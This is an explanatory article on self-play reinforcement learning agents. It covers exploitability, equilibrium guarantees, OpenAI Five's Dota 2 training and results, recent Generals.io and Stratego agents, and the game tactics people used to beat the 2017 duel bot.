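# Learning speed and robustness of self-play agents

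## What is a self-play agent, and how can one be strong without being robust?

A self-play agent is a program that learns a competitive game by playing against copies of itself. It starts with nearly random moves and improves by learning which moves beat an equally good opponent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists backgammon, chess, Go, Hex, poker and StarCraft II among the games in which self-play had already produced superhuman play, and the system it describes added the video game Dota 2. Some self-play agents passed professional players after only weeks or months of training. Some also lost, more than once and in much the same way, to opponents who had found a weakness. Both can be true of one agent because "strong" can mean either that it beats most opponents or that no opponent has a reliable way to beat it.

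### How self-play works

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) describes the standard cycle. The agent observes part of the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. After many repetitions, a learning algorithm uses the record to change how the agent acts, in order to increase its expected total reward. In a game, the simplest reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, though designers often add smaller rewards for useful events along the way.

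The learning algorithm changes the agent's policy, which is the rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to a probability for each available action. For rock-paper-scissors, a policy is three numbers that add up to 1. For Dota 2, Berner and colleagues used a neural network with about 159 million adjustable parameters, which takes in the history of observations and outputs probabilities over thousands of possible actions. The agent then draws its next action at random according to those probabilities.

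A game also needs an opponent, and in self-play the policy plays that part too. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why this is convenient. In a symmetric game, where both sides have the same options, one policy can sit in both seats, provided the program relabels the state so that each side sees its own pieces as "mine". A contest between two learners then becomes a problem that ordinary single-agent methods can handle. The loop runs like this:

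1. Play. The current policy plays games against a copy of itself.
2. Record. The program stores what each side observed, what it did and what reward followed.
3. Adjust. The learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that actions which brought more reward than expected become more probable, and actions which brought less become rarer.
4. Replace. The adjusted policy takes over the opponent's seat as well, and the loop starts again.

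Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against a copy of this policy, paper averages 0.1 points a game (it beats rock 40% of the time and loses to scissors 30% of the time), rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.1. A single pass therefore makes paper more likely. After step 4 the opponent plays more paper too, and scissors soon looks like the better choice. Each pass improves the policy against the opponent it has just played, but whether the policy also improves against other opponents depends on the game. In some games it can keep cycling through the same strategies.

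Self-play can generate a lot of training data, because an agent with a simulator can play as many games as its owners' computers can run, always against an opponent near its own level. But at every round the learner assumes that all its opponents use its own current strategy, as the pseudo-code in *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows. People don't play this way. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) identifies this as the method's central drawback, since the opponents an agent meets after training may behave very differently from the copies it trained with.

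Many systems relax the assumption by keeping old opponents. Gavin and Bronz, for instance, trained a team of simulated drones to catch another drone in nets. The pursuers practised against a pool of saved evader policies. Once they did well enough against the whole pool, the program saved a snapshot of the pursuers for the evader to practise against, and training switched to the evader. The saved snapshots are frozen policies, meaning their parameters no longer change.

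An agent's policy is usually also frozen when it plays people. A frozen policy that takes in the history of the game can still vary its moves in response to what the opponent has just done, but it does not learn from losing. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a poker program whose fixed strategy does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. If someone finds a line of play that an agent with a frozen policy handles badly, the same line should work about as well the next day.

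### Dota 2 and OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, who defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a structure called the ancient in the enemy base. Heroes collect gold, which buys items, and experience, which raises their level and strengthens their abilities, so a small early lead can grow. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base throughout the game and are a steady source of gold. Fog covers every part of the map not near a team's own units or buildings, so players must guess where the enemy is and what it is planning. A game lasts about 45 minutes on average, according to OpenAI's post *OpenAI Five* (2018). A program that acts on every fourth frame makes roughly 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

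Between June 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. The system used five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero, which started from random parameters and learned through self-play. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to nil in a version of Dota 2 that allowed 17 of the 117 heroes.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

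A player's strength is usually reported as an average over a field of opponents, either as a win rate or as a rating. During training, OpenAI used TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results, on a scale where random play sits at 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means that the better agent wins 80% of games. The field consisted of 83 fixed reference agents, most of them from OpenAI Five's own training history. Such a rating is a sensible way to track progress, but it gives little information about how the agent would do against opponents who play unlike any version of OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues were also careful about their results against humans. They wrote that beating the champions in one match did not prove a broad understanding of what the human community could come up with, and they opened the system to the public partly to see whether anyone could exploit it consistently.

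That question is about the worst case, and the measure for it is exploitability. Take a symmetric game for two players in which whatever one wins the other loses (a zero-sum game), and write $u(\sigma, \pi)$ for the expected payoff of an opponent who plays strategy $\sigma$ against the policy $\pi$. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi).$$

In words, it is the most any opponent can expect to win per game against $\pi$. A strategy that reaches this maximum is a best response to $\pi$. The number cannot fall below zero, because an opponent can always copy $\pi$ and break even. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula for games in which the two seats differ. The best-responding opponent takes each seat half of the time, and the formula averages the results. In a symmetric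 game both seats give the same result, so the formula reduces to the one above.

In rock-paper-scissors, the calculation involves only the three constant strategies, because the payoff of any mixture is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the largest. The table gives the opponent's average payoff per game.

| Policy | Against constant rock | Against constant paper | Against constant scissors | Exploitability |
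|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The player that slightly favors rock loses an average of 0.1 points a game to an opponent that always plays paper, and no other strategy beats it by more. A player that always plays rock is as exploitable as a policy can be, because it loses every game to that same opponent.

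If these policies enter a tournament where 95% of the opponents always throw scissors and 5% always throw paper, constant rock wins 95% of its games and scores 0.90 points a game. The slightly biased player scores 0.09, and the player who mixes evenly averages 0. The ranking by tournament score is the exact reverse of the ranking by exploitability, and constant rock still loses every game to paper. Its 95% win rate depends on the field as much as on the player. If 95% of the opponents had thrown paper instead, constant rock would have finished last.

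The example works because rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive: paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, yet paper does not beat scissors. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts such games with transitive ones, in which a strategy also beats everything its defeated opponent can beat, so all strategies can be ranked from weakest to strongest. A player who can beat the champion of a transitive game must therefore be better overall, whereas in a non-transitive game that player may lose to nearly everyone else. Real games mix transitive and non-transitive elements, and games with hidden information tend to contain cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors, which is why Rudolph and colleagues distrust head-to-head results as a measure of strength. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing against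 a fixed set of opponents in such games can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks but can be exploited themselves.

Exploiting opponents can still be worthwhile. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker agents that try to profit from poor play, instead uses the best response as a ceiling on what any player could win from a given fixed opponent. Against the 40/30/30 player, the ceiling is 0.1 points a game. Constant paper reaches it, while an even mixture wins nothing on average. But constant paper has an exploitability of 1, so it loses a full point a game if the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Brown and Sandholm describe the same danger in poker, where leaving the safe strategy to punish an opponent's mistakes makes a player exploitable, except in certain restricted cases.

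### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

The safe strategy is a Nash equilibrium strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose in expectation, even to an opponent who knows it in full. To see why in the symmetric case, suppose that both players using $\pi$ is an equilibrium. By symmetry, each expects a payoff of 0. Neither gains by switching, so $u(\sigma, \pi) \le 0$ for every strategy $\sigma$, and the exploitability of $\pi$ is therefore zero. For games whose rules favour one seat, Brown and Sandholm add the condition that the players alternate sides. The strategy can still lose single games, because the guarantee covers only the expected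 payoff.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player can't be exploited but only breaks even on average. In large games, people make mistakes constantly, so a strategy that only avoids being exploited wins as those mistakes add up. According to Rudolph and colleagues, even a policy with low but positive exploitability tends to win reliably in complex games. This is a good reason to aim for equilibrium, but it does not show that self-play reaches it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* reports convergence proofs for zero-sum games in which both sides see everything, such as chess and Go, but warns that with hidden information, self-play can oscillate and produce a policy that opponents easily exploit.

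The guarantee doesn't hold in games with more than two sides, even for a perfect equilibrium strategy. Ge and colleagues show this with a voting game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody gains or loses anything. Otherwise, the two in the majority each gain half a point and the third player loses a point. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose a point, and everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium for the same reason. An agent that has learned in self-play to choose 0 has therefore learned an equilibrium strategy, but it loses a point in every game with two players who have settled on 1. Self-play from scratch can't avoid this, because the agent has no way to learn during training which convention unfamiliar players will follow.

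Even without a clash of conventions, an equilibrium strategy can fail when two opponents change strategy together. MacQueen and Wright construct a game in which player 0 can relax or defend while players 1 and 2 each choose whom to attack. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, player 0 can relax. This is an equilibrium because if only one attacker switched to player 0, it would gain from player 0 exactly what it lost to the other attacker. But if both switch, both profit, and player 0 loses to both. An equilibrium protects only against one player changing strategy at a time, which covers every possible opponent when there are two sides but not when there are three. Self-play can still produce excellent players in such games. Pluribus, for example, beat elite professionals at six-player poker without any such guarantee.

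Dota 2 has ten players but only two sides, and Ge and colleagues consider it mostly similar to a two-player zero-sum game. An equilibrium strategy for a whole team would then be safe in the sense described above. Nobody knows how close OpenAI Five came to one, because calculating exploitability requires a best response, and finding an exact best response means working through the entire game. Rudolph and colleagues did this for five games with millions of distinct situations each, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) puts the two-player poker game of limit Texas hold'em, with roughly $10^{14}$ decision points, at the edge of what is feasible, and the no-limit version beyond it. For games as large as Dota 2, the practical approach is to look for opponents that beat the agent. An opponent that wins 60% of its games against an agent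 shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.2 (0.6 minus 0.4). If nobody finds such an opponent, the agent's exploitability remains unknown.

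## How do self-play agents overtake human players so quickly?

The best-known early examples come from board games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat world champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games before it turned to self-play. Berner and colleagues recount that its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, dropped the human games. During training, they searched through possible continuations to find better moves for the network to learn from. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, and that AlphaZero needed four hours to pass the chess program Stockfish. Dota 2 took months, but OpenAI published enough dated results to trace the agent's progress.

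### From amateur level to the world champions

OpenAI started in 2017 with a reduced form of Dota 2 in which one hero fights another. *More on Dota 2* (2017) tracks the bot's progress by the matchmaking rating (MMR) of its human opponents. 15% of Dota players have an MMR below 1,500, 58% are below 3,000 and 99.99% are below 7,500. On 8 May a tester rated 1,500 said he was improving faster than the bot. It beat him in early June, and by the end of the month it was winning most games against a tester rated 3,000. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500. On 7 August it beat three current or former professionals, though Pajkatt won one of his three games. It beat Arteezy 10–0 on 9 August, the leading one-against-one player Sumail 6–0 on 10 August, and the former world champion Dendi 2–0 on 11 August.

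OpenAI attributed that month's improvement to every part of the system, including new features, better algorithms and larger scale. Between the matches against Arteezy and Sumail, for instance, the bot gained three TrueSkill points, one from an updated, separately trained component for the opening seconds of the game and two from further training. The dates therefore reflect both the engineers' changes to the system and how fast it learned through self-play.

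The full five-against-five game followed in 2018. The table combines the results OpenAI published that June with the list of major matches in the paper by Berner and colleagues. The first two dates refer to the versions that played.

| Date | Opponents | OpenAI Five's result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2018 | OpenAI staff team, about average for Dota players | Won 1, lost 1 |
| 6 June 2018 | The same team, a team from the game's publisher Valve, and a team of strong players from the audience | Won every game |
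| June 2018 | An amateur team (93rd percentile) and a semi-professional team (99th percentile) | Won two of the first three games against each |
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark match against five players at the 99.95th percentile | Won 2, lost 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (professional, in private) | Won 1, lost 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | Lost both games |
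| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (professional, in private) | Won 3 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (professional, in private) | Won 4 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (professional, in private) | Won 3 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | Won 2 |

In less than three months, the system went from an even match with an average team to beating a team that included four players with professional experience. Beating the world champions took another eight months. The rules also moved closer to the normal game during this time, so the table understates the progress. In the June games against staff and audience teams, both sides had to use the same heroes. Until mid-August, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. Normally, a team shares one courier, which enemies can kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that training with the normal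 courier began only six days before the two losses of 22–23 August, and that those games stayed close for the first 20 to 35 minutes. OpenAI did not blame the courier change for the losses and concluded that the system needed more training, among other things.

OpenAI Five overtook human players largely through more training. OpenAI measured the computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work by a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. OpenAI (2018) estimates that the duel bot of 2017 used 8 units, the OpenAI Five of 6 June 2018 used 11, and the Benchmark version used 35. The version that beat OG used 770 ± 50. That figure covers only adjusting the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Playing the games and choosing the moves accounted for another 60%.

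OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement between the August losses and the April victory to eight times as much training compute. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, although the test used the newest release of Dota 2, which favored the newer agent. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for a game this long and complex, and was surprised that it mainly needed more scale.

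### Why evenly matched games are useful for learning

A learning agent needs games whose results depend on what it does. Suppose it wins with probability $p$, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its average score is $2p-1$, and the variance of the score, a measure of how much results differ from game to game, is

$$1-(2p-1)^2 = 4p(1-p).$$

The variance of the results is highest, at 1, when the agent wins half its games, and falls to about 0.04 when it wins 99% of them. It is equally low for a beginner who plays only world champions and loses 99 games out of 100. The beginner loses almost every game whatever they try, so the results contain little information about which moves were better.

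In self-play the win rate stays near one half without anyone arranging it, because the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. Each new skill also changes what the next opponent can do. On 9 August 2017, a few hours before the match with Arteezy, OpenAI's staff noticed that the newest duel bot kept losing health in the first wave of creeps. They considered going back to an older version, but the bot turned out to be baiting its training opponents into attacking too aggressively. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the bait without anyone designing an exercise for it, and the problem went away.

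An agent that trains against a fixed program lacks this automatic adjustment, so its developer has to supply one. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) describes an agent that a developer called ToraxXx built for the strategy game Warcraft III. It played against the game's built-in AI on the "insane" setting, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. During training, the training program kept adjusting the built-in AI's income so that the agent won about half its games. The agent ended with a 90% win rate against the "insane" setting. A single desktop computer was enough for training because the agent received numbers describing the game instead of images of the screen. The win rate is impressive for one machine, but the agent had practised against the same built-in AI, so the result does not show how it would fare against people.

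Two evenly matched players who move at random in a large game may never reach a win, which leaves them no reward to learn from. OpenAI therefore added a shaped reward, which gives the agent extra points for events such as kills and gold. When OpenAI tested the duel bot with a reward only for winning, the bot still reached semi-professional level, but it learned about ten times more slowly and partly stalled on the way. Berner and colleagues repeated the test on a small scale with the five-hero game. Without the extra rewards, the agent reached a TrueSkill of 155, well above the 100 or so of a hand-written program that can defeat beginners, but it needed far more games than an agent with the shaped reward.

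In its first games with the extra rewards, OpenAI Five's heroes walked aimlessly around the map. Within several hours the system had learned basic ideas such as collecting gold from creeps, and within several days it consistently used basic human strategies, such as moving heroes around the map to gain an advantage in one area.

### Thousands of games at once

Self-play agents also overtake human players quickly because they play so many games. In June 2018 OpenAI's system used 256 graphics processors (GPUs) and 128,000 processor cores to play about 180 years of Dota 2 every day. Over the ten-month project, it averaged about 250 years of play per training day.

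One might guess that the games ran at high speed. In fact they ran at about half the normal speed, because Berner and colleagues found that they could then run slightly more than twice as many games in parallel. At that pace, 250 years of play a day implies about 180,000 games in progress at any moment. The training system divided the work among several groups of machines:

1. Ordinary processors ran the games. In about 80% of them the newest policy played itself, and in the rest it played an older version.
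2. A pool of GPUs ran the neural network and sent each hero's next action back to the games.
3. After every 256 decisions, about 34 seconds of game time, the game machines sent off what had happened, without waiting for the game to end.
4. A second pool of GPUs used this data to adjust the network. After every 32 adjustments it published a new version for the games to use.

The learning algorithm in the last step was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is designed to keep each change to the agent small. With OpenAI's settings, PPO removes the incentive to raise or lower the probability of an action by more than about 20% in a single round of learning. Strong play therefore has to come from a very large number of small changes. The later training run called Rerun had made about 1.7 million such changes by its 42nd day.

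Each adjustment is based on a batch of recorded decisions, and bigger batches help because the evidence is noisy. A Dota 2 team can win despite a terrible decision, or a teammate can make a mistake just after a good one. Averaging over many decisions cancels much of this luck. The largest batches covered about 2.9 million time steps, each including decisions for all five heroes.

To find out how much the batch size mattered, Berner and colleagues trained small agents with different batch sizes and compared how quickly they reached a given TrueSkill rating $T$:

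$$\text{speedup}(T)=\frac{\text{network versions the baseline needed to reach } T}{\text{network versions the test run needed to reach } T}.$$

The baseline used batches of about 123,000 time steps. With batches eight times as large, the size later used in Rerun, agents reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. Rerun took two months. With the smaller batches, it would have taken an estimated five months, and probably longer, because the benefit of larger batches seemed to grow as the agents became stronger.

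With eight times the hardware, training reached the same result 2.5 times faster but used 3.2 times as much computing. OpenAI had hoped for a proportional speedup, in which eight times the hardware would finish in an eighth of the time. The measurements come from roughly the first week of training, and OpenAI did not tune the learning rate separately for each batch size, so the exact trade-off may differ for a strong agent or a better-tuned one.

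### The cost of old and reused data

A large batch of data helps only if it reflects how the agent plays now. Berner and colleagues define the staleness of data as $M-N$, where $N$ is the version of the network that played the game and $M$ is the version learning from it. Early in the project, the machines running the games sent data only after a game ended. A game could take up to two hours, so some data arrived several hours and thousands of network updates late. Learning from this data was often useless and sometimes made the agent worse.

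The data becomes outdated because it reflects how well actions worked for an earlier version of the agent. Suppose that version usually lost fights near the enemy's towers. Training on its records would teach the agent to stay away. After a few thousand adjustments, the agent may fight so much better that the same attack is a good idea, but training on the old records would still discourage it.

In the experiments, learning slowed significantly at a staleness of only about eight versions, which is a delay of a few minutes in a project that lasted months. The final system aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1, so the game machines sent their data about once a minute.

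Reusing data also slowed training, which could take twice as long when the system learned from each sample two or three times. With eight uses, the agent sometimes failed to become competent. The likely cause is overfitting, where the network adapts to accidents in one set of games instead of learning what works in general. OpenAI therefore tried to use each sample only about once. This shortens training time but requires a constant supply of new games, whereas a person can learn by thinking hard about a single defeat.

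### Changing the game without starting again

While the agent trained, OpenAI enlarged its network and gave it control over more parts of the game, and Valve released new versions of Dota 2. OpenAI carried the trained network over after each major change instead of following the usual practice of training a new agent from scratch. It called this procedure surgery and performed it more than twenty times.

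Adding a new piece of information to the agent's input shows how surgery works. Suppose one layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$. The engineers add the new input $x_{\text{new}}$ and set all of its weights to zero:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx.$$

The output is unchanged, so the agent plays exactly as well as before. If the new information is useful, training moves the weights away from zero.

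In August 2018 the team doubled the size of the network's memory, which raised the number of parameters from about 44 million to 157 million. They gave the new weights small random values, because setting them all to zero would have left the new units identical to one another throughout training. They made these values as large as they could without a noticeable drop in the agent's rating.

When the team gave the agent control over "buyback", which brings a dead hero back into the game for a price, the agent used it badly at first. All the copies in training made the same mistake, so the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. The team solved this by introducing such actions in a small share of the training games and gradually raising that share to 100%.

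Surgery let OpenAI switch to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG. Berner and colleagues calculate that training from scratch after each of the twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they add that they would probably have made fewer changes in that case.

### Rerun: how long the learning itself took

After the match against OG, the team trained a second agent from random parameters, using the final versions of the game, network and training program. This run, called Rerun, measures learning time without the time spent developing the system. The first two columns below come from the paper, and the third follows from them.

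| Day of training | TrueSkill | Average gain per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 13 | 210 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 232 | 3.1 |
| 33 | 245 | 1.0 |
| 42 | 258 | 1.4 |

The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, so Rerun reached that level about six weeks after starting from random play. Rerun gained four fifths of its rating in the first 13 days. The small acceleration at the end may be related to the training settings, which the team changed several times during the run.

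Part of the slowdown comes from the scale, on which a gap of 8.3 points means an 80% win rate at every level of play. At the bottom, a new version can win 80% of its games by walking in a sensible direction. Near the top, the same gain requires better decisions against an opponent that makes few obvious mistakes. Berner and colleagues suggest that OpenAI Five rose steeply at first because it is easier to learn to beat bad agents consistently. The later gains were still large in practice. By day 20, Rerun was 22 points below the agent that had beaten OG and would have lost most games to it.

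Rerun took two months and used about 150 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used. When the team stopped the run, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving. Surgery had therefore limited the older agent, which levelled off at a lower standard than one trained from scratch on the finished system.

Rerun used a program, a reward and a set of training methods that had taken the team much longer than two months to get right, so its result does not show that OpenAI could have beaten the world champions in that time. With these in place, Rerun took only weeks to go from random play to a level above that of the agent that beat the champions.

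### Weeks for the agent, lifetimes of play

Learning over the same weeks looks much less efficient when measured in games. Greg Brockman of OpenAI estimated that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours of play to become a professional, according to *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*. In June 2018 the system played 180 years of Dota 2 a day, or about 1.6 million hours, which is as much as 80 to 130 people would need to become professionals. By April 2019 OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years, at least about 20,000 times as much as Brockman estimated a person needs.

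In 2018 OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up the part of the map that was easiest for it to defend in order to take over the enemy's equivalent. Professionals had come to regard this as the best approach only in the previous few years. The commentator and former professional Blitz said he had played for eight years before he learned it, in one conversation with another team. OpenAI Five found it without being told, after a few months of training. But OpenAI's computers got through eight years of play in less than an hour and a half, so those months contained far more play than Blitz's eight years.

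People can also learn quickly from the agents. Dozens of professionals practised against the 2017 duel bot in the months after its public debut. That August, OpenAI's semi-professional tester used a strategy he had learned from the bot to surprise Arteezy in a game.

Some of the agents' advantage over people did not come from practice. OpenAI Five received the position, health and items of every visible unit at once, while a human player has to look at different parts of the map and click to check some of the details. The 2017 duel bot reacted in 67 milliseconds and the June 2018 version of OpenAI Five in 80, much faster than the typical human time of about 250 milliseconds. The final version of OpenAI Five was slower, averaging 217 milliseconds. OpenAI argued that such differences matter most in one-against-one play, which is a reason to be more cautious about the duel bot's rapid rise than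 about OpenAI Five's victory over OG.

People also helped the agents by choosing which events to reward and writing rules for which items to buy and which abilities to improve. Limiting the number of heroes made the task easier too. OpenAI reported that going from 5 to 18 heroes barely slowed training. But when the team later tried pools of up to 25, the agent played the new heroes only at about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks of training. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG, so it played that match with 17 heroes. OpenAI had not yet worked out whether the network was too small or the new heroes needed more training time.

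### Cheaper agents in 2025 and 2026

More recent agents have reached the top level in smaller games with far less hardware. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, report that their program for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of enemy pieces, cost a few thousand dollars. Earlier attempts cost millions without reaching the level of the best humans. The program beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to 1, with 4 draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Despite its lower cost, it still needed far more games than a person to learn. It had played 163 million games against itself, while someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

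The best-documented recent case is an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and tries to capture the other player's general. Fog hides everything except a player's own cells and the ones next to them. Owned cells produce soldiers, so an early lead tends to grow, as it does in Dota 2. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained their agent for seven days on four GPUs. The agent has about 15 million parameters, a tenth as many as OpenAI Five. It started from random play, used no human games, received a reward only for winning or losing, and always played against its current self.

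A fast simulator made this possible. It runs entirely on the GPU and can process more than 40 million game turns a second when the players move at random. Training is slower, because the network has to choose the moves and learn from them. Even so, the paper's settings imply that the agent went through about 40 billion turns. At the online game's pace of two turns a second, that is roughly 630 years of play in a week. (*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough of the project, gives a total of 260 billion timesteps, which is too many for this run alone.)

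Getting a first win was also a problem here, because an agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general on a full-sized map. Straka and colleagues started with the two generals two to six cells apart and increased the distance in stages. The agent advanced to the next stage once it could win 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

Two other methods made a measurable difference:

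- **Learning from the decisions that mattered.** Many positions come from games that are already decided, where the choice of move changes little. The agent learned only from the quarter of its decisions whose results differed most from what it had expected, in either direction. This cut the time for one round of training from about 20 seconds to 9. In 24-hour tests that kept a quarter, a half or three quarters of the decisions, the agents finished on average 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of agents that learned from everything, which corresponds to winning about 70% to 80% of games against them.
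- **Averaging the network over time.** The agent that played people used an average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Except in the first few thousand rounds, it was stronger than the newest network, by 65 Elo points on average. The authors suspect that the average retains ways of dealing with opponents that the newest network no longer meets.

Straka and colleagues also tested whether extra rewards for having more soldiers and land would help. After a day of training, agents with these rewards were about 150 Elo points ahead of agents without them. After two days the lead had fallen to about 90 points, and it varied a great deal between runs. At least in this game, such rewards mainly sped up early training. The final agent trained without them for much longer and became stronger than any human opponent.

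From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the agent played on the game's public ranking ladder with a frozen policy, running on a laptop without a GPU. It was first in all ten weekly rankings that overlapped with this period and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won 88% of games against people rated below 80 and 70% against those rated 100 or more. By 20 September, its record against the two highest-rated humans was 189 wins to 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and 32 to 18 against shimatetsu.

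This is much better evidence than a short exhibition match, because the opponents had time to study the agent. Mithraaaa played it 249 times in the two months and still lost about three quarters of the games, which suggests he never found a reliable way to beat it. But the agent also lost 201 rated games, including 9 of its 21 against a player called KyIe VaIentine and 7 of 39 against another bot. Straka and colleagues list the losses by opponent but don't describe the games, so it is unclear whether the winners outplayed the agent in different ways or exploited the same weakness more than once.

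## What happens when an opponent plays in a way the agent has not met?

People create situations that a self-play agent never met while training against copies of itself, sometimes by accident and sometimes to find a weakness. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents faced it at a public event in 2017, in two matches against professionals in 2018, and in four days of open play in 2019.

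### Why unfamiliar situations lead to errors

A neural network produces an output for any input. OpenAI Five turns about 16,000 numbers describing the game into action probabilities, whether or not anything similar came up in training, and it has no output that means a situation is unfamiliar. If the situation resembles familiar ones in the ways that matter, the action will probably be sensible. Otherwise, the action is a by-product of what the network learned about different situations.

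The agent's estimate of who is winning has the same limitation. Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five to predict its chance of victory. But the network learned from half-minute pieces of games, and only the last piece of a game shows who won. For a piece ending at time $t_2$, they therefore trained the network towards this target:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the game ended in this piece and the agent won} \\ 0 & \text{if the game ended in this piece and the agent lost} \\ \hat{y}(t_2) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

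Here $\hat{y}(t_2)$ is the network's own prediction at the end of the piece. Game results first correct the predictions for the last half-minute. Those improved predictions then serve as targets for the half-minute before, and so on back to the start. If a situation never occurs in training, no result corrects the prediction for it.

OpenAI also used these predictions to choose heroes before a game. In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice. OG later chose Riki, the hero the program rated as the best available, but people play Riki very differently from OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five had played Riki on both sides in its training games, so the estimate could not account for how OG would play the hero.

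Training also does little to correct the agent's play in very rare situations. Even the largest training batches covered only a few million time steps, so an event that happens once in ten million steps is missing from most batches. When it does appear, the other steps in the batch outweigh it. How the agent itself plays affects which situations are rare. If no version of the agent tries a plan, the plan never enters the training data, even if it would work.

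OpenAI Five can still react within a game when its policy is frozen, because its network has a memory that it updates as it plays. For much of the agent's early training, its inputs left out the areas where a spell called shrapnel was raining down. According to OpenAI, the agent learned to walk out of these areas once its health started falling, but not to avoid them.

The agent's memory starts empty in each game, so it carries nothing over from a defeat. It chooses its actions partly at random, so a trick that beat it once may fail the next time. But a trick that works in 30% of games will keep working in about 30%, and the person using it may get better at it.

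### How people beat the 2017 duel bot

OpenAI's duel bot lost to the professional Pajkatt on 7 August 2017 when he used a strategy it had not met in training. Pajkatt bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight, then healed himself with the wand and other items. OpenAI explained that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but had never played anyone with an early wand. In training, the bot could use only a few dozen sets of items that OpenAI had approved, which did not include Pajkatt's. OpenAI added his set so that the bot could practise against it.

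At The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, OpenAI also let visitors try to beat the bot by any means. The professional Sumail had called it unbeatable after his 6–0 defeat. The visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three ways to win:

- **Pulling creeps.** A player attracted the bot's creeps as soon as they appeared and kept doing so with each new wave. Dozens of creeps ended up chasing the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
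- **Buying speed.** Two items, the orb of venom and the wind lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, after which the player needed only one more.
- **Attacking at once.** Several players rated 6,000 to 7,000 killed the bot at the lowest level by landing three to five razes, a damage spell, in quick succession.

Only the creep trick clearly depends on a situation that self-play left out. The razes took a lot of skill and might have beaten a bot that had met them before. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the bot. A player called SirActionSlacks tried to distract it with his courier, but it didn't work.

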